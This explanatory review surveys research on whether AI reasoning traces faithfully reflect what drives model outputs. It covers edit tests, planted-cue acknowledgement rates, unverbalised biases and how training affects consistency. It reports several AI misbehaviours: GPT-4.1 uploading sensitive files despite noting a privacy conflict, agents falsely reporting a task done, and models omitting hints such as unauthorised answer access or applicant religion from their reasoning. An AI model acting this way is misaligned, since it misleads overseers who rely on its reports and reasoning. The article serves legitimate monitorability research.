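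In *Just Do It!?* (2025), GPT-4.1 noted in its reasoning that uploading sensitive files to a public folder would conflict with privacy, then started the upload anyway. Bad aim can't explain this mismatch. A supervisor who read only the reasoning would probably have expected the model to stop.

Newer models can also be wrong about whether their action worked. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), Gemini 4 and a DeepSeek model had to sit on a couch in a simulator. Both issued the command to sit, reported that they were seated and stopped, but the simulator's check found that neither was sitting. Their reasoning matched their commands, so only checking the outcome could reveal the mistake.

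## Does changing the reasoning change the output?

A poem about a harbour can match the plan in the model's reasoning without depending on it, because the prompt may have produced both. To find out whether the plan affected the poem, researchers need to keep the prompt fixed, change the reasoning and see whether the poem changes.

The results can differ sharply from a consistency rate, as they did for the driving models ORION and Alpamayo 1.5.

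### Four tests from 2023

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) introduced four tests that researchers still use. The paper predates reasoning models, so it used a 175-billion-parameter chat model prompted to think step by step. The model answered questions from eight multiple-choice benchmarks, and its reasoning traces averaged only four sentences.

| Test | Change to the trace | Result that would suggest post-hoc reasoning | What else could explain that result |
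|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut it short and ask for the answer | The answer is the same as with the full trace | The opening sentences contained all the reasoning that mattered |
| Adding a mistake | Put an error in one sentence and let the model continue | The answer stays the same | The model noticed the error and repaired it |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the beginning and let the model continue | None by itself | An unchanged answer fits a model that uses the meaning as well as one that ignores the trace |
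| Filler | Replace it with rows of dots | The model does as well as with the real trace | The model uses the extra tokens for calculations it doesn't write down |

In early answering tests, the trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

Adding mistakes to the reasoning gave a similar ranking. On a scale from 0, where the answer never changes, to 1, where it always does, the algebra problems scored 0.52 and the easiest science questions 0.07. In one problem, the model had to find 24% of 30%. After the researchers changed the 24% in its trace to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

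Filler didn't improve accuracy over having no trace, so the extra tokens alone weren't helping the model. Paraphrasing left accuracy about the same, which is evidence against information hidden in the exact wording. But Lanham and colleagues compared accuracy in the paraphrasing test, not individual answers, so some answers could have changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right without affecting the total.

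A low score doesn't necessarily mean a trace is misleading. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without a trace, so the trace could change little, but it could still have described the model's reasoning accurately. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful, and that they had no independent way to observe the model's real reasoning process.

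This also complicates the finding that larger models are less faithful. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. The larger model may simply have needed the written steps less.

The choice of test can also affect the conclusion. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) used these tests to compare languages with more and less training data. On knowledge questions, adding mistakes to the traces or paraphrasing them showed that models relied more on their traces in languages with less data. Replacing the traces with filler showed a significant trend in that direction under only one of three scoring methods.

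### How newer models handle errors

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partial solutions to school maths problems and asked the models to finish them. They compared the models' accuracy after correct and altered beginnings, using 100 problems for each of five types of alteration.

| Alteration | Average fall in accuracy (points) | Largest fall (points) |
|---|---|---|
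| Wrong result in a calculation | 18.0 | 58 (Ministral 3B) |
| Change of units, such as minutes to seconds | 8.6 | 33 (Ministral 3B) |
| False equation attributed to the problem's author | 2.8 | 17 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Missing steps | 2.2 | 15 (Ministral 3B) |
| Irrelevant extra steps | 0.4 | 6 (Ministral 3B) |

Small models had by far the most trouble with wrong calculations. Ministral 3B fell from 80% to 22%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 99% to 92% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't fall. The unit results are less reliable because many of the problems didn't specify a unit, so a correct answer in seconds could count as wrong.

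These solutions came from the dataset, and a model may treat someone else's work differently from its own. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) instead altered the models' own traces. They tested nine open reasoning models on maths, science and logic problems that all nine had solved. At five points in each trace, they made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, inserting a passage from Wikipedia or paraphrasing everything up to that point. They then sampled eight continuations.

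The models usually still reached the correct answer in at least five of the eight. After a Wikipedia passage about slavery, one model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and returned to the problem. But Wikipedia text more than doubled the length of the remaining reasoning for a 7-billion-parameter model and increased it by 665% for the smallest model.

Paraphrasing, a supposedly harmless change, caused the most consistent loss of accuracy. Normally, about 15% of the sentences in a trace expressed doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". After a paraphrase, only about 8% of the following sentences did, and most models wrote shorter traces. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that models need these expressions of doubt to recover from errors. But the paraphrase replaced all of the trace written so far, while the other changes affected only one step, so the size of the edit may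 also have contributed to the loss.

They also tried adding "Wait" after each change on the logic problems. This raised the recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points when the change started an unrelated line of thought early in the trace. It raised the rate by less than one point after a wrong step, perhaps because the models already recovered from most of those.

### Did the model ignore the mistake or repair it?

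Because models can recover from mistakes in their traces, an unchanged answer in the mistake test doesn't show whether the model used its trace. It may not have used the trace at all, or it may have detected the mistake and corrected it.

A model given faulty reasoning may correct the error explicitly or recalculate without identifying it. In one of Aravindan and Kejriwal's examples, a solution contained the false statement that 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash called it a typo and corrected it to 33. Mistral Large wrote that it would check the solution for mistakes, then recalculated everything without identifying the error. A test that compares only final answers would classify both models as unaffected by the reasoning trace.

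Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to separate the possibilities by reading what models wrote after the mistake. They distinguished three outcomes: error propagation, where the model follows the mistake to a wrong answer; explicit self-correction; and "silent bypass", where the model continues correctly without mentioning the mistake. Gemma-2-9B propagated the error in 3.9% of cases on school maths, 22.3% on general knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks.

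Self-correction was much harder to distinguish from bypass. Depending on the instructions to the model judge, silent bypass made up from 4% to 89% of the cases in which the error didn't propagate. Two human annotators agreed best with the judge whose instructions required an explicit correction, which gave the 89% figure. So most recoveries probably involved no explicit correction. That doesn't show that the model ignored the trace, because it could have detected an error and recalculated silently, much as Mistral Large did.

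Jia and Mu attribute almost all of the explained variation in error propagation to task difficulty and less than 1% to error type. That seems to understate the importance of error type, because on one set of hard arithmetic problems, changed numbers propagated in 64.5% of cases but misleading text in only 18.6%.

They found much less propagation in a DeepSeek reasoning model, between 2.7% and 16.8%. However, for this model they edited the explanation that follows the trace. If the original trace was still available, the model could have taken the correct answer from it.

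In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) started the traces of 12 open reasoning models with a flawed argument for a wrong answer. A model could then abandon that argument and still count as consistent, but only if it identified the flaw rather than switching silently.

But the overall score also requires the new reasoning or the new answer to take a different position from the original. Under the published formula, a model that finds the flaw, explains it and returns to its first answer still fails. The repair objection therefore applies to this score too, although Han and colleagues report that inconsistency caused more failures than a lack of change.

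Overall, 50.3% of cases passed, but the rate was 70.2% for legal questions, 28.1% for maths and 24.2% for writing code. Han and colleagues suggest that maths and code force a model to fix an error before it can finish, which leads to more silent corrections. For code, they judged each program only by whether it passed a set of tests, so a program that failed because of an unrelated bug would look as if it had followed the flawed argument.

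Open-ended tasks can avoid the repair problem because the researcher can replace one acceptable choice with another, such as a final image of a gull instead of a lamp, which leaves the model no mistake to correct. The replacement still needs to be consistent with the rest of the trace, because if the plan mentions both endings, the model may try to resolve the conflict.

### Which steps are necessary, and which are sufficient?

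Some researchers test one step of the trace at a time. A step is necessary if removing it changes the answer, and sufficient if the model gives the same answer with that step alone. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, calculate both as averages over the n steps of a trace:

necessity = (1/n) Σᵢ [y₋ᵢ ≠ y]

sufficiency = (1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ = y]

Here y is the original answer, y₋ᵢ is the answer without step i, and yᵢ is the answer with only step i. The brackets are again 1 for true and 0 for false. Basu and Chakraborty multiply necessity by (1 − sufficiency), which gives a high score when the answer depends on many steps and no single step is enough to produce it.

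They tested 16 models. The table shows some of their results for judging whether a film review is positive or negative, and for school maths problems.

| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Maths: necessity | Maths: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
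| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that o4-mini reasons through its steps and that GPT-5.4's steps mostly don't affect its answers. But o4-mini's score on the reviews is suspicious because a single step led to the original answer in only 1.6% of cases, while random guesses between the two possible answers would match it about half the time. The model probably often failed to give a usable answer, and the calculation counted this as a change. Both figures may therefore reflect a disrupted format more than a dependence on the reasoning. The steps also come from o4-mini's reply, not its full reasoning trace, which OpenAI hides.

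Low necessity is also ambiguous because a trace can be redundant. If it contains the same useful fact twice, removing either sentence changes nothing, although removing both might. If a trace had two separate lines of reasoning, each sufficient for the answer, necessity would be zero, because removing any single step would leave at least one line intact. Basu and Chakraborty's claim that GPT-5.4 would need at least 1,000 independent lines of reasoning to explain a necessity of 0.1% in this way therefore doesn't follow.

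Testing the trace as a whole avoids this problem. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* measures sufficiency by H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the trace is known. Repetition within the trace doesn't affect this measure.

Neither approach shows what information a model has without the trace. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that editing the text may leave the same information in the model's parameters. For example, deleting "lighthouses have lamps" from a plan doesn't remove that fact from the parameters.

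### Comparing the edit with a harmless one

A changed answer is ambiguous too, since almost any edit can change a model's answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Compared to What?* by editing prompts. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. It also changed 14.1% of its answers when they only paraphrased one sentence, so the first figure alone does not establish gender bias.

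Rewording a trace can also change the answer, even when the meaning stays the same. If inserting a mistake changes 15% of answers and a harmless rewording changes 14%, there is little evidence that the model responded to the mistake's meaning. Yang and colleagues therefore compare the effect of each edit with that of a paraphrase.

The paraphrase should change about as many words as the edit. In one test, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrased share of the text grew from 5% to 60%. Comparing a one-word edit with a complete paraphrase would hide a real effect, and comparing a large edit with a one-word paraphrase could create a false one.

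Sampling the unedited version again is useful but not enough. Models give different answers on different attempts, so a single attempt can be misleading. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), a Llama model had seemed to need a hint to solve certain problems, but it solved 59% of them on a second attempt without the hint. In Yang and colleagues' reanalysis of a study of medical advice, 14 of 24 effects were larger than this random variation, but only two of those were also larger than the effect of paraphrasing.

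An edit may still have had an effect even if it changed no more answers than the paraphrase baseline. The reanalysis used only 100 medical cases, and a paraphrase can alter the meaning slightly, which makes the baseline too high. The method can detect strong effects, though. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed the answer 84 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did.

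A paraphrase of a reasoning trace also has to preserve its tone. The rewrites by von Recum and colleagues removed expressions of doubt and reduced accuracy, so they would not work well as a harmless baseline. Yang and colleagues' most sensitive measures don't work for a poem, because they compare the probabilities of a fixed set of answers.

### Testing the plan for a poem

Two poems written from the same plan will almost never be identical, so counting changed outputs doesn't show whether editing the plan had an effect. The test should edit one feature that a judge can recognise in any poem. The user shouldn't have requested that feature, because the model may reject an edit that conflicts with the prompt. The same principle applies to editing details in image plans.

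Suppose the user asks only for a short poem about a harbour, and the model's trace includes "End on the lamp going out." To test whether this line determines the ending, a researcher prepares three versions of the trace. The first is the original. The second has "End on a gull taking off" instead, with every other mention of the ending changed to match. The third has a paraphrase of about the same length, "Finish as the lamp goes dark."

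The model then writes 200 poems from each version, and a judge who can't see the traces records which ones end on a gull. These are invented results:

| Version of the trace | Poems ending on a gull | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 of 200 | 12% |
| Paraphrased | 34 of 200 | 17% |
| Edited to end on a gull | 124 of 200 | 62% |

The 62% can't all be credited to the edit, because 12% of the poems ended on a gull anyway. Subtracting that original rate leaves 50 percentage points. The paraphrase raised the rate by 5 points without mentioning a gull, so the researcher subtracts those as well:

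net effect = (62 − 12) − (17 − 12) = 45 percentage points

The original rate cancels out, so the net effect is the edited rate minus the paraphrased rate. The original rate is still worth measuring because it shows how much the paraphrase disturbed the poems. The 5-point rise here could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the net effect is about 36 to 54 points, so the plan clearly influenced the ending.

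That interval applies only to this prompt and this edit. To draw conclusions about the model, the researcher would need many prompts and several kinds of edit, since a model might follow its plans for endings but not for the number of lines. Checking a feature that the edit shouldn't affect, such as length, also helps. If the gull version made the poems much longer, the edit may have disrupted the writing more generally.

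The researcher must also decide whether to keep the rest of the trace fixed or let the model continue reasoning from the edit. Keeping it fixed tests whether the edited words influence the poem directly. Letting the model continue includes any effect through later steps, but the model may reverse the edit in those steps. The two methods can give different results, so a study should specify which one it used.

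A net effect close to zero could mean that the model chose the ending before it wrote the plan, or that it can't carry out the instruction. The researcher could check the second explanation by moving the instruction to the user's prompt, as in the test of BAGEL's image plans.

Even a large effect would be evidence only that the edited part of the trace influenced the output. If the original plan was to end on the lamp "because that closes the night", the gull experiment shows that the choice of ending mattered, but it doesn't test the reason. To test that, the researcher could keep the lamp and change the reason to "because it leaves the ships in danger". If the poems stayed the same, the plan would have determined the ending, but the stated reason would have had no detectable effect.

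## Does the reasoning mention what influenced the output?

The gull experiment tests a plan already in the trace, so it can't reveal an influence that the trace leaves out, such as a sample poem in the prompt that also ends on a lamp. Researchers look for such omissions by planting an influence and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions it.

### The planted-cue test

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, before reasoning models existed. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these changed models' answers without appearing in the chain of thought. The usual version now has four steps:

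1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that favours a different option, such as a professor's opinion.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer switches to the option that the cue favours.
4. Count how many of those traces acknowledge the cue.

acknowledgement rate = switches with an acknowledgement in the trace ÷ all switches to the cue's option

Most papers call this a faithfulness rate, but it covers only one known influence, the cue. A trace that mentions the cue could still misdescribe whatever else influenced the output.

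Some answers would have switched to the cue's option anyway, because models vary from one attempt to the next. The trace has no reason to credit the cue in those cases, so they make the rate too low. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) describes a correction, which divides the rate by the share of switches that chance can't explain. If s is the share of questions on which the answer switched to the cue's option, and r is the share that would have switched to it anyway, then

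corrected rate = acknowledgement rate ÷ (1 − r/s)

Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers switch, 50 of them by chance, and the traces for 120 of those 300 acknowledge the cue. The uncorrected rate is 120/300, or 40%, and the corrected rate is 120/250, or 48%. The corrected rate is too high if any of the 120 acknowledgements came from chance switches.

The rate also doesn't measure how often cues change the answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves that a system can score 100% by removing the hint whenever the explanation doesn't credit it, then answering again. The only answers that still follow the hint are then the ones whose explanations credit it. The proof requires a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but it shows that the rate can rise either because hints influence fewer answers or because explanations credit them more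 often.

### Rates from 25% to 90%

The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), where Anthropic gave two reasoning models several kinds of hints. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. For a more troubling group of hints, which included a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

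The traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Models also mentioned the hint less often on harder questions. But some of the hints were correct, so a model could have taken a hint, worked through the problem and confirmed the answer. Omitting the hint would then be less misleading than inventing an argument for a wrong answer.

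These rates are low, but older kinds of model did worse. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) compared three reasoning models with models such as GPT-4o and found that the reasoning models described the cues that influenced them much more reliably.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases with a text hint, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace in each case depended on the hint. The acknowledgement rate was 69.7% overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size had little to do with the rate.

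DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice the figure Anthropic reported for it. Young suggests that the version of R1 may have changed and that the judges applied different criteria. Young's hints were also more explicit. One told the model to use an answer obtained through unauthorized access, whereas Anthropic's version left that decision to the model. A model told to use such an answer seems more likely to discuss it.

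These rates don't include the correction for chance switches. Young set the models' temperature to zero to reduce random variation, but adding even an irrelevant sentence to a prompt can change an answer, as harmless paraphrases did with the medical questions.

### What counts as an acknowledgement?

In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A keyword search for patterns such as "the professor suggested" gave an acknowledgement rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three model judges for the cases without a keyword match raised the rate to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged every case independently, gave a rate of 69.7%.

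The difference depended heavily on the type of hint:

| Hint | Content | Keywords and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag labelled as the answer key contains this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
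| Unethical | Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The overall keyword rate of 74.4% may be wrong, because the paper's keyword rates for the five types of hint imply a total of about 82%. The totals for the other two methods match their breakdowns.

Much of the disagreement is about traces in which the model mentions the hint but doesn't credit it for the answer. For example, a model might note the professor's suggestion, say it will analyze the question carefully itself, and arrive at the same answer. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet doesn't, because the model presents its own analysis as the reason. In 883 of the sycophancy cases, the keywords and panel found an acknowledgement and Sonnet didn't, while the reverse happened in only 2.

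Young considers both readings defensible. Sonnet's reading seems closer to the test's purpose, since the model had given a different answer before it saw the professor's opinion. If the model then claims it reached the new answer independently, that is probably misleading, although some of these switches will have happened by chance. The looser reading is still useful to a supervisor who only needs to know that there was a hint and can investigate from there.

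Sonnet could also count too much as a mention. For example, it counted a remark that one answer fitted "the expected format" as a reference to the metadata, which seems doubtful. There were no human labels, so each method's error rate is unknown.

The method can change which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 with the keywords and panel (98.9%) but seventh with Sonnet (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. *Lie to Me* describes the rankings as stable, which is hard to reconcile with these changes.

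Overall rates also depend on the mix of hints. The grader and unethical hints made up 59% of the switches and had the highest acknowledgment rates with Sonnet. Weighting all five hint types equally would lower the overall rate from 69.7% to 63.3%. Qwen3.5-27B's rate also varied by hint type. It acknowledged 96.4% of the grader hints that influenced it but only 24.2% of the professor's suggestions.

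### The trace and the answer shown to the user

Most users see the final answer and at most a summary of the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for hint-related keywords separately in the trace and in the answer, using 10,506 cases from the same experiment:

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
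| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The keywords appeared in about 88% of the traces but only a third of the answers. GPT-OSS-120B had the largest gap, with keywords in 93% of its traces and none of its 819 answers. Qwen3.5-27B had the lowest rate of mentioning the hint in the trace but not in the answer, at 19.6%.

The true rate of acknowledgement is almost certainly lower than 88%, because the keywords include common words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in a long trace for other reasons. For example, if a chemistry trace described a result as "consistent with" a theory, the search would count this as a reference to the model's earlier answer. For that type of hint, keywords appeared in the trace or answer in about 83% of cases, but Sonnet found a real acknowledgement in only 35.5%. Counting the same words in traces written without the hint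 would show how many of the matches are accidental.

Young's interpretation of the gap as systematic suppression goes too far, because the prompt asked the model to select exactly one answer. A reply that only names an option cannot mention the professor, so it doesn't show what the model would have disclosed in a longer reply. Still, anyone who reads only the answers will miss most of the hints that appear in the traces.

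*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted hints in the reasoning trace itself, such as a passage arguing that the model should leave out Einstein, and tested whether the model would disclose their influence. The hints affected the outputs, but the models did not disclose this. However, failing to mention an inserted passage doesn't necessarily mean that a model is hiding its own reasoning.

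### Questions without a right answer

The rates so far come from multiple-choice questions, so they don't necessarily apply to poems, programs or pictures. Young warns that models may behave differently in open-ended tasks, where they have more freedom to construct other justifications.

Researchers also have to change the method and compare how often one feature appears across many poems, as in the gull experiment. Suppose 20 of 200 harbour poems end on a lamp, and this rises to 100 of 200 when the prompt includes a sample poem with that ending. If the traces for 40 of those 100 poems mention the sample, the uncorrected acknowledgement rate is 40%. About 20 of the 100 poems would have ended on a lamp anyway, so the corrected rate is 40/80, or 50%.

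The closest existing test uses contested questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models scenarios such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt included evidence of the user's preference, such as liberal or conservative politics. This evidence was either a direct summary or raw material like emails and browsing history, and it appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

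The test requires more than a mention of the cue. The trace must state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), which reuses the test, gives its judge examples such as "so I'll lean toward". Gema and colleagues calculate three rates:

- **Cue-following rate:** the share of answers that take the user's side.
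- **Verbalized commitment rate:** the share of those answers whose trace states the decision to tailor.
- **Unverbalized adoption rate:** cue-following rate × (1 − verbalized commitment rate).

If half of the answers follow the preference and 60% of their traces state the decision, the unverbalized adoption rate is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of all answers. Unlike the usual acknowledgement rate, this third rate accounts for how often the cue succeeds.

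All 15 models stated the decision less often when the preference came from a tool, even though the cue was worded identically. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. When that material came from a tool, about a quarter of DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers followed the preference without a stated decision.

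Instructing models to attribute relevant information to its source did not reliably help. In tests by Gema and colleagues, the instruction narrowed the gap between tool and user cues in unverbalized adoption (using a cue without mentioning it) for seven models and widened it for four. For the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because they more often failed to mention cues in the user's message, so most of the narrowing does not reflect better disclosure.

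In some of the apparent omissions, the cue may not have influenced the answer. Each scenario appears once with each preference, so a model that ignored the cue and always favoured the same side would match the user half the time. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by excluding cases in which the model took a firm position without the cue. But they check this with only one response per random seed, which could miss a weaker leaning. The overall cue-following rates are 43% to 58%, so a substantial number of matches could still be accidental. If tool cues influence models less, accidental matches would make up more of the answers that match them, and fewer traces would state a decision to tailor the answer.

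The rates also depend on the judge. The published rates use Claude Haiku 4.5, and a second judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, found more stated decisions for every model. The differences between types of cue were the same with both judges. The answers are free text, but the judge classifies each one only by whether it takes the user's side, so the test still differs from creative writing.

### Influences that nobody planted

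A planted cue is artificial, and researchers find only the influence they put there. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues instead paired ordinary questions, asking "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Answering yes to both is contradictory, and so is answering no to both unless X and Y are the same size.

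Models sometimes contradicted themselves systematically, writing a coherent argument each time. The paper's preliminary explanation is that the model is biased towards yes or no on that kind of question, and the trace contains reasons for the answer the bias favours. Each argument can look fine alone, so checking each trace only against its own answer would miss the contradiction.

The rates for reversed questions reached 13% for one production model but were 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. These low rates are consistent with Anthropic's finding that the same two models usually don't mention hints in their reasoning. Anthropic counted only answers that a hint had influenced, whereas the rates for reversed questions are shares of all pairs, including those where nothing went wrong. Reversed questions also detect only biases strong enough to produce a contradiction.

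*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) automates the search for unmentioned influences. A language model reads a sample of job, loan or university applications and proposes factors that might affect a decision, such as gender or writing style. It then writes two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without. The researchers count a factor as an unverbalized bias if it significantly shifts the tested model's decisions but that model cites it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where its decision flipped.

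In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion. It cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In other cases, models favoured Black-sounding names or female candidates by about 3 to 5 percentage points.

The 12.4% needs to be corrected for chance flips, as a planted-cue rate does. The significance level reported for the religion effect implies that roughly 355 of 2,500 decisions flipped in either direction. The 3.7-point difference is only about 92 decisions, so most of the flips could be chance, and a faithful trace would not cite religion in those. If every citation came from the 92, the model cited religion in nearly half of the decisions that religion affected. The bias still appears real, but the traces may omit religion's influence less often than the raw figure suggests.

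### Testing the reasons that a trace gives

While these tests look for missing reasons, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a way to test the stated ones in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*. The researcher identifies the factors described as decisive in the trace, changes them in the prompt and runs the model again. The trace passes if the stated reasoning explains the difference between the two outputs. Pres and colleagues present this as a general framework and also suggest training models on it.

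For example, a user asks for a harbour poem for a lighthouse keeper's retirement, and the reasoning trace contains "End on the lamp going out, because she's retiring." A researcher then changes the occasion to the keeper's first day at work. If just as many poems end on the lamp going out, retirement was probably not the reason, or not the only one. The comparison also needs a baseline with a harmless edit, such as a different name for the keeper.

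This test suits generative tasks because it doesn't need a right answer, and the reasons in the trace determine what to change. But it works only for reasons that refer to something in the prompt. If the stated reason is "because that closes the night", there may be nothing to edit. Redundancy is a problem here too, since a trace could fail if it gives two reasons and either is enough to produce the output. A trace can also pass while omitting another influence, so the test complements planted cues but can't replace them.

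### Can an incomplete trace still be useful?

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, argues that critics draw too broad a conclusion from results like Anthropic's. METR accepts that people can't take everything in a trace at face value, but it asks whether traces contain enough information to monitor models in practice, which is a lower standard than recording every influence. It prefers to think of the trace more as a scratchpad that helps a model with memory and planning than as a story about the model's reasoning.

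On this view, a model can easily omit a hint that gives it the answer, because using the hint takes no work. A complicated plan is harder to omit if the model has to write down the steps to carry it out. PulseAugur's *AI chain-of-thought reasoning is informative for safety analysis despite unfaithfulness*, an automated summary of METR's experiments, reports that models were almost always faithful when the task required written reasoning. It also reports that a detector could identify with high accuracy when a model had used a clue, even if the trace didn't mention it.

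Anthropic concedes much of this point. Its questions weren't hard enough to require a trace, and it acknowledges that models may have to reveal their reasoning on harder tasks. The 25% and 39% figures are therefore poor estimates of how often a model could hide a long, difficult plan. METR's detector is less reassuring if it depends on knowing which clue to look for, since a supervisor usually won't know.

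The contested questions are a harder case for METR. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna score how strongly each answer seemed tailored to the user, with and without access to the trace. With the trace, it scored a response that followed the cue above one that didn't 71% to 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The trace added only one or two percentage points when the cue was in the user's message, and didn't clearly help when the cue came from a tool. It added two to three points for a weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini.

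The two sets of results can both be right, because taking the user's side of an argument requires little planning. Many creative choices also require little planning. A model can end a poem on a lamp because of a sample in the prompt without reasoning in writing, so METR's argument gives little reason to expect the trace to mention the sample. The argument applies better to a long program or a multi-step action, where the model may need the trace to keep track of its work.

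## Can training make reasoning and output agree?

A model that can do a task without written reasoning may write a trace that has little to do with its answer. Training can make this mismatch more or less common, depending on what it rewards.

### How a correct answer rewards the wrong reasoning

One test question in *CORA* is whether a traffic cone or a trailer is closer to the camera. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B concluded in its trace that the trailer was closer, then answered "traffic cone", which was correct. The model had been trained with ordinary outcome-based reinforcement learning, where a correct answer earns almost all of the reward and the required format earns the rest. In training, this response would have earned the same reward as one with sound reasoning, and the update would have made both the correct answer and the false claim about the trailer more likely.

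Outcome rewards encourage useful traces when reasoning helps the model reach the right answer, but on some tasks it hardly helps. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested five open models that other developers had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. They replaced each model's reasoning with a short statement that it was ready to answer. In 20 of 25 comparisons, accuracy changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. On such questions, rewarding accuracy does little to train the model to base its answer on the trace.

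### Mismatches during and after training

*CORA* followed four small Qwen models through reinforcement learning on spatial questions, maths problems and visual puzzles, and collected about 719,000 responses from early, middle and late in training. GPT-5 extracted the conclusion of each reasoning trace and compared it with the final answer. A response counted as inconsistent if the two differed or if the trace reached no conclusion.

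Inconsistency between reasoning and output persisted throughout training and often increased. After training, the inconsistency rate on test questions ranged from 8% to 100%, depending on the model and the benchmark. When the final answer and the trace's conclusion disagreed, the final answer was right more often. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on PuzzleVQA, a set of visual puzzles, about 78% of the inconsistent responses had the correct answer.

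The 100% figure is for the smallest model, also on PuzzleVQA. That model probably wrote mostly empty or generic traces, since it seems unlikely that a model would contradict itself every time.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar drift when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B themselves, mainly on counting and spatial questions. Accuracy rose with further training, but the traces disagreed with the answers more often. They used Qwen3-32B to judge whether the final judgment in each trace matched the answer. Two other model judges repeated the check, and all three agreed on 89% to 94% of examples, depending on the benchmark. Errors peculiar to one judge therefore probably don't explain the result, although the judges could share some mistakes.

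Inconsistency sometimes prevented a wrong answer. When Zhao and colleagues began the five open models' reasoning traces with a misleading argument, many correct answers followed traces that still supported the wrong option. The models least swayed by misleading text were also the least consistent.

### Where the "10 to 14 points" comes from

Basu and Chakraborty write that outcome-based reinforcement learning reduces faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while maintaining accuracy. They cite Han and colleagues, who compared versions of two 7-billion-parameter models. The scores are the percentage of cases that passed their test with a planted flawed argument:

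| Training after the base model | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 65.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7 | Not tested |
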